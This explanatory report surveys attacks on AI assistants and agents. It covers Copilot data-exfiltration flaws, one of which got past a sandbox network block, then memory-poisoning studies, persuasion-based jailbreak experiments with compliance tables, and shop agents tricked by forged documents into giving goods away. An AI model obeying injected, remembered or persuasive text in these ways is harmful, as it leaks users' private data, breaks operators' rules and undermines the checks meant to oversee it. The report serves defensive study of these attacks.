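The security company Varonis found both Reprompt and SearchLeak. Both attacks put the instructions in a link that opened Copilot, so the attacker had to persuade someone to click it but didn't need the retriever to find anything. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that Reprompt worked because Copilot's safeguards against leaks covered only the initial request. The attacker's server could then send further instructions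 based on earlier answers, so nobody could tell from the link alone what the attacker would take.

SearchLeak affected the business version of Copilot and could expose emails, meeting details, company files and one-time login codes (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). Stolen login codes could help an attacker break into other accounts. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Varonis later disclosed another one-click flaw, CoSnitch, in the consumer version, and its researchers found it partly by asking Copilot why it had refused their requests.

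The team that found EchoLeak also found its closest successor, ReLeak, after Cato Networks bought their company, Aim Security, in September 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three attacks, each starting with an email that got past Microsoft's injection classifier. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. Unlike EchoLeak as Ravia described it, these attacks could make Copilot retrieve confidential material for the attacker beyond what the employee's question had brought up.

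In the first ReLeak attack, Copilot put the data in an image address and Bing fetched it, much as the Teams service had done in EchoLeak. In the second, Copilot created a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background software opened the address while processing the file. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this could happen after the chat had ended, so a check on the displayed answer would have missed it. The third attack used Copilot's code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers got around the block and sent data directly to an outside server.

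The team reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers, but its researchers concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. That judgement is fair for the classifier, since an ordinary-looking email could still get past it. But the routes for sending data out were different from EchoLeak's, and two of them relied on Copilot's ability to create documents and run code. Each such feature gives a manipulated model another possible way to send data out, and Microsoft has to secure each one separately unless a program outside the model controls where private data can go, as in CaMeL.

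## False entries in an assistant's long-term memory

The EchoLeak email could expose only what was in Copilot's input when it wrote a single answer. A false note in an assistant's persistent memory can affect many answers, because the assistant rereads its notes in later sessions. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that 31 companies had tried to plant such notes as advertising, using links that contained instructions to remember the companies as trusted sources. It did not measure whether the links changed the assistants' advice. In experiments, agents usually followed a planted preference once it was in memory, but they often rejected a planted fact that they could check.

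### How a note outlasts the conversation it came from

An assistant's memory typically holds the user's preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions, such as to answer formally. The software keeps these notes outside the model, which itself doesn't change. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for attacks on memory, describes the process with two equations. Before session t, the software retrieves the notes relevant to the user's request xₜ:

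cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

When the session ends, it updates the memory:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here Mₜ is the memory after session t, ρ is the retrieval method, and U covers how the software selects, rewrites and merges notes. τₜ is the record of the session, including the user's words and the web pages and tool results that the assistant read. If a page in session 3 contains a false claim, the claim can enter M₃, and the assistant can retrieve it in any later session with a related request. The attacker doesn't need to do anything after session 3 and could even delete the page.

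In the Berlin example, only the finance team could publish spending limits, so an attacker had to compromise someone on that team. An assistant's memory lacks this protection because the assistant writes the entries itself, based on whatever it reads. In March, it might read on a stranger's web page that the company has raised its hotel limit to 400 euros and save that as a fact. When the employee asks about the limit in May, the note may no longer show where the figure came from. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* says that agents treat retrieved memories as their own experience rather than outside input. *Hidden in Memory*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, calls this kind of delayed attack "sleeper memory poisoning".

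An attack can fail at any of three stages, which *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) calls writing, retrieval and utilisation. The overall chance of success is therefore

Pr(success) = Pr(saved) × Pr(retrieved, if saved) × Pr(acted on, if retrieved)

A false memory entry doesn't have to keep the attacker's wording, as long as it keeps the meaning. A high success rate at one stage is weak evidence that the whole attack would work, and studies differ in which stages they test.

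### Links that asked assistants to remember a company

Many websites now have a "Summarise with AI" button, which opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the prompt contained the request for a summary that the reader expected, but also an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Because the text arrived through the user's input box, the assistant had good reason to treat it as the user's request.

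Microsoft's security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were meant to save a complete advertisement, including a list of product features, in the assistant's memory. Free software and website plug-ins make it easy to add such buttons, and their marketers promise to "build presence in AI memory".

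Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a site may trust the comments and forum posts on it too. The Cornell Tech experiments showed that a short public comment could mislead an agent even without such an instruction.

The figures count attempts. Microsoft used an invented website to show that clicking such a button could add the site to an assistant's saved memories, but it didn't report how many people clicked the real links, how many assistants saved the notes, or whether those assistants then recommended the companies more often. A researcher could test the last point by asking the same assistant the same questions with and without the note. Microsoft says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on a poisoned assistant's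 advice is hypothetical.

The count also includes only links sent by email, so more than 31 companies probably use such buttons. Even so, the evidence is not enough to support Microsoft's view that the technique is "already widespread".

There is less evidence of malicious use. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that researchers had produced most of the demonstrations. TechRadar reported that these demonstrations covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), describes another by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, in which injected text altered the session summaries of an agent built on Amazon's Bedrock service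 and the malicious instructions carried over into later sessions. On present evidence, promotional attempts are easy to find, while criminal ones are either rare or unnoticed. Unnoticed attacks are hard to rule out because a victim who gets bad advice has little reason to suspect a page from months earlier.

### From writing to memory directly to asking ordinary questions

In early experiments, researchers put the false entries into memory themselves. *AgentPoison* (2024) attacked three agents, used for driving, answering questions and working with health records. These agents look up records of similar past tasks to use as examples. The researchers added records containing a trigger, which is text tuned so that the agent would retrieve those records when a request contained it.

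Some of the records showed the agent taking a harmful action. For the driving agent, the researchers used a subtler version with only correct actions. They added the trigger to records of the car rightly stopping, so that the agent might learn to associate the trigger with stopping. A filter for false or dangerous records would have trouble catching these, because each one describes a sensible decision.

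*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that plants false records in an agent's memory without direct write access. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends requests and reads the replies. The requests lead the agent through a chain of reasoning that ends in the attacker's chosen result, and the agent saves this reasoning as an example of a completed task. The attacker gradually shortens the requests, so the later records contain less suspicious wording. When someone else asks the question the attacker targeted, the agent retrieves the records and may copy their reasoning.

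According to CISO2CISO, the researchers tested MINJA on a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. More than 95% of attempts to save a malicious record succeeded, and about 70% of attacks produced the intended result. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that the conditions were idealised and that few studies had tested such attacks in realistic deployments.

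MINJA also works only if several users share a memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker's requests would poison only the attacker's own assistant. Public customer-service agents that learn from all their conversations are therefore more exposed to this attack than personal assistants, which an outsider would have to reach through a link, a web page or an email.

Earlier work also made the simplifying assumption that an agent stores text unchanged. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that real systems often extract a few points and rewrite them, which can remove what the attacker needs. The paper's attack disguises its trigger as a name, since rewriting usually leaves names unchanged.

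### A saved preference that changed the choice of tool

A planted note can also affect what an agent does. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a saved preference could make an agent abandon a safe tool for a risky one. They selected 36 tools from each of two popular kits for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and created a safe and a risky version of each tool. The system prompt favoured the safe version, and the risky version's description marked it as harmful.

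The researchers first had the agent save a preference for the risky version. They then cleared the conversation, so that only memory could carry the preference forward, and gave the agent an ordinary task. The attack success rate was the share of later tasks in which the agent followed the planted preference.

With each of GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent used the risky tool in at least 35 of 36 tasks. It never did so with an empty memory or with harmless notes. In another test, the planted note contained an instruction to change the order of the agent's steps, for example to make a transfer before the audit that should come first. This worked in 52.8–69.4% of tasks.

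The preference for the risky tool still influenced the agent after more than 30 rounds of interaction. Even after being told in conversation to stop using the tool, the agent returned to it on later tasks in every test. Someone who notices an assistant's odd recommendations should therefore find and delete the note instead of just correcting the assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot and most other major assistants let users view and delete saved memories, but TechRadar notes that many people never check them.

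The system prompt favoured the attacker by telling the agent to put stored preferences ahead of its default guidelines. When Xu and colleagues removed this instruction in the LangChain tests, the success rate fell only to 94.4% for GPT-5 mini and Claude, and stayed at 100% for Gemini. Adding 100 harmless notes to the memory left the rate between 91.7% and 100%. Summarising the conversation before saving it had a larger effect, since the planted preference then reached memory in only 61.1–63.9% of cases, but the agent followed it in all of those cases.

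The high rates are less surprising given that users want an assistant to follow their saved preferences, and the agents had no way to tell that these preferences came from someone else. The study therefore mainly shows how much weight agents give a saved preference, even over a warning in a tool's description. An agent could follow saved preferences and still be safe if it could tell who had written them.

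False facts may be easier to resist. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker to plant credible memories and get them retrieved. The agent often retrieved the false value but still gave the true one, which it had obtained from an authoritative tool. A travel assistant could likewise check a remembered hotel limit against the current policy, but it may have no source other than memory for the user's favourite booking site.

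No single success rate is likely to apply to all assistants. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that attack success and the survival of the planted text both varied substantially with the system, the model and the attacker's goal.

### Why checks on single steps miss slow drift

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory. The colleague's article in Stuff lists four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The researchers recorded whether each attack succeeded and how the agent's behaviour changed over the sequence.

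Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could look like normal behaviour for much of a sequence, so tests that judge each step separately could miss them until their effects appear in later interactions. A backdoor entry does nothing until a particular kind of request arrives, so there is no bad behaviour to detect before then. Slow drift changes the agent's behaviour in steps that are each too small to raise an alarm.

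Suppose software rejects any note that changes the Berlin hotel limit by more than 10% from its previous value. An attacker raises the limit by exactly 10% in each of ten sessions. Every note passes, and the limit rises from 150 euros to about 389 (150 × 1.1¹⁰). Software that compared each note with the original limit would have rejected the second note, which raises the limit to 181.50 euros.

In some of the simulated attacks, the agent's behaviour became more worrying, then less so, before the attack took full effect, so a reassuring result partway through doesn't show that an attack has failed. The researchers recommend testing how behaviour develops over many interactions. Because they built the attack sequences themselves, the study can't show how often such attacks occur in practice.

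Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes a longer simulation in which this delay occurred. Researchers ran 80 agents in eight virtual worlds for 16 days and exposed them to malicious instructions, among other attacks. Some agents recognised the danger and warned others, but still saved the instructions in memory. In one case, agents had remembered a malicious address, and one of them visited it again about 46 hours later, which a one-day test would have missed.

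### Deciding what to save and how long to keep it

An assistant can ask the user before saving a note. This should work well against the links Microsoft found, because someone who wanted only a summary could see that the assistant was also about to save an endorsement. Users can judge notes about their own preferences more reliably than claims about an unfamiliar travel company. However, the requests interrupt users, people who see many of them may approve them without reading, and an agent working overnight has nobody to ask.

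Forcepoint proposes asking the user about a note only when it looks risky. According to TechRadar, Forcepoint's design stores each note with its source, the source type, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. The score rises if the wording is meant to shape future behaviour or if the note mentions a new vendor or contact. Notes about payments or security contacts get extra weight. If a new note contradicts an old one, the software holds the new one until the user decides.

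A score assigned when a note is saved can still miss harmful notes that look harmless. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *MemPoison*, found that such checks admit records that become harmful only later. DriftGuard (2026) cites an attack that splits its content into fragments that each look harmless alone. A second check, made when the assistant retrieves its notes, can consider them together and in light of the current task. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, combined a policy on what to save with a screen at retrieval, and reported far fewer successful attacks while the agent remained useful.

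Records of origin would help at both points, but only if the software records the right origin. A prompt from a "Summarise with AI" link looks like the user's own words unless the software records that it came from a link. Summaries pose a similar problem because they can mix the user's words with text from a web page. The cautious choice is to give the whole summary the trust level of its least reliable source, although the assistant will then treat some of the user's real preferences as doubtful.

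Kasabji recommends that companies review unverified notes and let them expire. In Forcepoint's example, hidden text on a web page about travel disruption names a fictitious firm as the official emergency booking provider. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that firm. A two-week limit on unconfirmed notes would have removed the entry in time, but it would also delete true and useful notes, such as a food allergy the user mentioned once. It also would not prevent harm within the two weeks.

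### Separate stores and tests over whole sequences

Xu and colleagues tried keeping the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate stores. In a stricter version, the system prompt also told the agent to ignore any preference that conflicted with a rule. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent still used the risky tool.

| Model | Kit | One store | Two stores | Two stores and a priority rule |
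|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | LangChain | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | LlamaIndex | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LangChain | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LlamaIndex | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LangChain | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LlamaIndex | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the priority rule, separating the stores usually made little difference. With the rule, the attack rarely worked on GPT-5 mini but always worked on Gemini in LlamaIndex. Separate stores still left the model to decide which text to obey, and most failures happened when the agent saw both the rule and the preference but treated a strongly worded preference as a rule.

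A separate store for notes from outside content could have the same weakness if the model reads everything together. The software could instead leave those notes out whenever the agent is about to pay, book or send something. This would give stronger protection but would prevent the agent from using what it had learned on the web for some of the tasks users want help with. Kasabji also advises having a person approve each irreversible action, such as a payment or contract.

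Testing whole sequences takes more time and computing than checking single prompts, because a tester has to plant the false text early, run the agent through many sessions, and see what happens later. Identifying which memory changed the agent's behaviour takes even more. *DriftGuard* measures how much each retrieved memory contributed to the change, which can require replaying the sequence once per memory. A company might therefore reserve this analysis for cases where money or confidential data is at stake.

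## Experiments that used human persuasion techniques on language models

An attacker can also try to persuade a model directly in a chat. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasion techniques that work on people also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the requests it should have refused when the message was meant to be neutral, and with 72.0% when the message used a persuasion technique. Later tests on newer models found smaller effects on average, and one technique made some models less likely to comply.

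### Seven principles and two requests

The seven principles come from the work of Robert Cialdini, a psychologist and co-author of the study. For each principle, the researchers wrote pairs of messages with similar length, tone and context. In both authority messages, the user claims that someone said the model would help. That person is an unknown man with no knowledge of AI in the control message and a famous AI developer in the persuasive one. Any difference in compliance should therefore come from the famous name.

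The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to give a way to make a regulated drug. They ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations of two requests, seven persuasion principles and two versions of each message. The attack success rate here is the share of conversations in which the model complied.

| Principle | What it relies on | Insult: control | Insult: persuasive | Drug: control | Drug: persuasive |
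|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier, smaller "yes" | 18.8% | 100% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Liking | Praise | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | What others have done | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
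| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

Commitment had the largest effect. The user first asked for a milder insult or for a way to make a harmless substance. Once the model had answered, it complied with the real request, for a harsher insult or a way to make a drug, in all 2,000 conversations. Averaged over the two requests, commitment raised compliance by about 90 percentage points and reciprocity raised it by about nine. Praise made no difference to compliance with the drug request, but the model already complied with the control message almost every time, so compliance could hardly rise.

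A language model scored the responses, after the researchers had checked a sample by hand. The scores reflected whether a response gave a method for making the drug, not whether the method would work, so the rates don't show how often a user would have received useful instructions.

### How much the neutral wording mattered

The control messages changed the results almost as much as the persuasive ones. All seven controls for the drug request asked for the same thing, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%, and for the insult from 2.1% to 90.4%. The commitment controls contained only the request, and the model complied with about 10% of them. The overall control rate of 33.3% therefore overstates how often the model complied when someone simply asked.

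Some controls also contained a weaker form of the principle. In the reciprocity control, the user still claimed to have done the model a smaller favour, which may be why the measured effect was so small. Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because each result depends on how they worded the principle.

The researchers repeated the test with three other insults and two other regulated drugs, in 70,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance from 22.2% to 50.6%. This gain of about 28 percentage points was smaller than the 39-point gain in the main test. Commitment was again the most reliable technique, but the ranking of the other techniques changed.

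The requests were also fairly mild, since an insult does little harm to someone who has asked for it. A pilot tested 49 combinations of request and principle on GPT-4o, a larger model. In 12 of them, the model always complied with the control, so persuasion could not raise compliance. In another ten, it never complied with either version. Across the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance only from 23% to 33%.

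### Forty techniques and hundreds of attempts

An earlier study, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), tried persuasion on more dangerous requests. It groups 40 persuasion techniques into 13 strategies, based on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. Some of the techniques are honest, such as citing evidence, and others are dishonest, such as making false promises.

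The researchers trained a model to rewrite any harmful request using a chosen technique, then tried 33,600 rewritten requests on GPT-3.5, which had refused every request in its plain form. Logical argument and endorsement by an authority were among the most successful techniques, working more than 60% of the time for some types of request. Threats were generally less effective.

The best-known figure from these experiments is an attack success rate of at least 92% on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, meaning the share of 50 harmful requests that eventually worked. The researchers tried all 40 techniques on a request and repeated the whole set up to ten times, for up to 400 attempts per request. An attack that worked on only 1% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in 400 attempts about 98% of the time. The result is a good reason to worry about persistent attackers, but it doesn't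 measure how persuasive a single message is.

The comparison with plain requests also mixes persuasion with other changes. One rewritten request claimed a professional purpose, and another asked for only a high-level description. Either change might make a request seem more acceptable even without social pressure. Meincke and colleagues' matched pairs separate persuasion from such changes better, though imperfectly.

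Two Claude models resisted every attempt in three rounds of the 40 techniques. Zeng and colleagues tried several existing defences for the other models. On GPT-4, the most effective was rewording each request before the model read it, but this lowered the attacks' success rate only from 92% to 60%, presumably because the reworded text still contained the persuasive argument. By December 2025, these single-message attacks had become much weaker against well-guarded commercial models, according to *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025), which tested five of the techniques.

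### How persuasion fits among other attacks

Zeng and colleagues sorted appeals by the technique a persuader uses. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, a classification of prompt injections published in October, sort them by what the text changes in the model's decision to act. They list six possibilities:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how easily a check can read it
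- the reason to comply
- the situation or role in which the text places the model
- the form of the response

Social engineering gives a model a reason to comply, such as a false claim that a manager has approved a payment. Text formatted to look like a system prompt instead changes where an instruction appears to come from. Software can prevent outsiders from producing the genuine role labels that mark a message's source, but it can't prevent them from claiming that a request is urgent.

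PIAtlas covers only attacks that override instructions from an operator or user. Most of the persuasion experiments instead attempted jailbreaks, which get a model to break its safety training. The same appeal can serve either purpose. For example, the restructuring email that OpenAI described claimed full authorisation, much as the authority messages in the experiments claimed an expert's backing.

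Damianakis and Psounis also collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and classified several thousand of them. The attacks usually combined several techniques. Testing one principle at a time helps show what each contributes, but it may underestimate an attacker who combines authority, urgency and flattery in one conversation.

### Newer models that reason before answering

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers ran 126,000 conversations with requests about six regulated substances, again using matched pairs of messages.

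Persuasion techniques raised the models' compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, followed by unity, which raised it from 23% to 45%. Praise and reciprocity each added about seven percentage points. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19 of them.

These rates include partial answers that left out important details. The researchers also chose substances for which the models had sometimes refused and sometimes complied in a pilot. This was a sensible way to detect an effect, but it means the study doesn't show that persuasion would work on a request that a model refuses every time.

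The gain of 16 points is much smaller than the 39 points in the 2025 study, but reasoning may not explain the difference. The models, requests, messages and scoring also changed, and the researchers didn't run the same models with reasoning turned off. The follow-up does show that reasoning doesn't remove the effect. The written reasoning sometimes included a description of the tactic, such as a remark that the user was trying flattery.

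When that happened, compliance fell sharply, two of the researchers told Dolan (2026) in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*. They had to make some appeals less obvious to get any effect. The 16 points therefore measure the effect of carefully adapted messages, and a clumsy appeal might do nothing or make a refusal more likely.

### When a refusal helps the next request

Salespeople sometimes start with a request so large that the customer refuses, and then ask for what they really want. This "door-in-the-face" technique raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0% in the 1975 experiment that established it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested it on nine models in August 2026.

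Each of the 60 test questions asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution. The larger version of each question asked for a complete ranking, presented as objectively correct, with an insult for anyone who disagreed. The table compares how often each model answered the smaller question when it was asked directly and when it followed the larger request.

| Model | Asked directly | After the larger request | Change in points |
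|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to distinguish from chance. The other changes were large, but some were increases and some were decreases, so a technique that works on one company's model can backfire on another's. The decreases don't seem to come from models detecting the tactic, since none of the 5,400 replies mentioned a persuasion tactic.

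The gains also disappeared on refused requests from public safety tests, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model gained significantly on these requests, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Changing what the request asked for had a far larger effect. When Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the model answered 263 of them on all four attempts. On this evidence, the door-in-the-face technique is a poor way to get dangerous instructions, although it can draw out opinions that a model would otherwise withhold.

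Longer arguments can also overcome refusals. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), one model spent five turns pressing another to write an essay defending a false claim. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the essay in 51% of conversations, Qwen3.5 in 24% and Grok 4.20 in 11%. The topic mattered as much as the model. Opus wrote the essay in all 30 of its conversations about creationism, but across the three models, only one of the 90 conversations about Holocaust denial produced an essay. Some of the other 89 failed because the attacking model itself declined to argue the case.

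These rates don't isolate the effect of persuasion, because the attacking model was told to recast the essay as a fictional character's speech if the target kept refusing, and the experiment didn't include a comparison with five turns of neutral requests. An essay also counted even if the target later retracted it or attached a note calling it one-sided.

### Why authority and commitment affect a text predictor

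A language model predicts its reply from the text of a message, including any expert's name in it. In human writing, people often accept what an expert recommends. A model that has learned this pattern may be more likely to give a helpful reply after an expert's name than after a stranger's, even if it doesn't respect the expert or believe that the expert said anything.

Commitment adds the model's own earlier answer to the conversation, which gives an example of the assistant complying rather than just a claim by the user. A conversation in which an assistant has just answered one question usually continues with an answer to the next, especially if the questions are similar, and this may be why commitment works so reliably.

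Jordan suggests a similar explanation for the door-in-the-face results, which is that a model tends to continue the policy set by its previous reply. A model that has refused to rank and insult can still give a modest opinion without contradicting itself, but sharing a smaller portion of forbidden instructions would contradict its earlier refusal. This doesn't explain why an unrelated refusal raised compliance on Opus 5 and lowered it on Haiku 4.5. Training may play a part in that difference.

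The two main explanations for this susceptibility are that models absorb the patterns from human writing and that later training strengthens them. Meincke and colleagues think both contribute. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Raters tend to prefer polite and cooperative replies, so this training may also teach the model to give way under social pressure.

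Some evidence suggests the effect comes from human writing. The researchers told Dolan that a claimed survey of people made models more likely to comply, while a claimed survey of AIs had no effect. Human writing contains many examples of people following other people but few of anyone following an AI. But in the 2025 study, a social-proof message citing other language models still raised compliance with the insult request from 90.4% to 95.8%.

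The differences between companies' models suggest that later training affects how models respond to persuasion. If all the models had just copied the same human habits, the door-in-the-face technique should have moved them in the same direction. Zeng and colleagues likewise suggested that Anthropic's use of feedback from AI might explain why the Claude models resisted. Neither comparison is conclusive, because companies also train on different text and publish little about it.

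A better test would compare the same model before and after the later training. Let C₀ and P₀ be its compliance with control and persuasive messages before that training, and C₁ and P₁ the same rates afterwards. The contribution of the later training is then

(P₁ − C₁) − (P₀ − C₀)

If persuasion added 12 points before later training and 16 points after it, most of the effect would come from the original training text and four points from the later training. Some developers release both versions of a model, so outside researchers could run this test. The earlier version would have no settled habit of refusing, so researchers would need to start every conversation with either version by showing the same examples of an assistant declining similar requests.

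Researchers could also train two copies of a model from the same starting point, rewarding one for agreeable answers and the other for giving the same answer with and without social pressure. The second kind of training differs from teaching a model to rank instructions by who gave them, because an ordinary user can apply pressure without claiming a higher rank. If the second copy resisted persuasion and remained equally helpful with legitimate requests, developers could reduce models' susceptibility to persuasion even if it originally came from human writing.

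## Deployed agents deceived by people with no authority over them

A stranger who persuades an agent that runs a shop or manages a mailbox can take goods, money or private files, whereas the persuasion experiments measured what a model would write in reply. In 2025, employees and journalists persuaded an Anthropic shopkeeping agent to give away its stock, partly by using forged company documents. In early 2026, a researcher copied the name of another agent's owner and got the agent to delete its own memory files. Neither deception required technical skill or special access, because both agents were supposed to reply to people on ordinary chat channels.

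### A shop that gave discounts to anyone who asked

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, opened the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt over Slack with the customers, who were Anthropic employees.

Anthropic reported that employees soon talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, which many others used to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than they had cost. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

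The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. A discount isn't dangerous, so safety training does little to make a model refuse one. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant customers' requests.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost, and added a supervising agent called Seymour Cash. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports mixed results for the supervisor. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item rather than part of it.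 Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash's supervision.

It helped more to make Claudius follow a fixed procedure, which required it to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic, and loss-making weeks became rare. The models and tools had also improved, and employees had grown tired of haggling, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the procedure.

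Claudius still had trouble working out who held which position. During a vote on the supervising agent's name, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", the suggestion of a colleague named Mihir, and Claudius accepted the claim. When the employee proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had won election as the actual chief executive. The experimenters had to give the job back to Cash.

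### The forged board meeting

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal's newsroom became the first outside group to test the shop, as Joanna Stern describes in a Journal article republished by To Vima. The first version, which also ran on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it, but became easier to influence after nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius declared a one-day free-for-all. Another journalist then cited a made-up company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and it set every price to zero. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

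After a week, the newsroom received a version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It rejected price cuts and special orders at first. The reporter behind the Soviet story then produced a PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newsroom. She also forged board meeting notes that named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the notes, the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's power to approve decisions. Claudius relayed this to Cash, and after the two discussed it, Cash accepted it and everything became free again.

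The supervisor accepted the forged claim that a higher authority had removed its powers. Discussing the claim with Claudius was a poor check because both agents ran on the same model and had seen the same false evidence.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as instructions and conversations filled its context. Andon's Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the agent was very good at a single task but became "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. This explanation fits the first version's behaviour after the channel opened to more people, but it is less convincing for the second version, which gave in to one well-prepared forgery. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions of Claude it offers to the public, so the results may overstate how easily people could deceive those versions.

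### Personal agents that strangers could contact

In February 2026, 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to deceive or break a group of personal agents, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues report in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers built them with OpenClaw and gave each one a separate virtual machine, memory files, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands on their machines and edit their own instructions. Each had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could contact it too.

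The researchers were looking for examples of failure and did not count how often each attack worked, so the study shows what can go wrong with such agents but not how likely it is.

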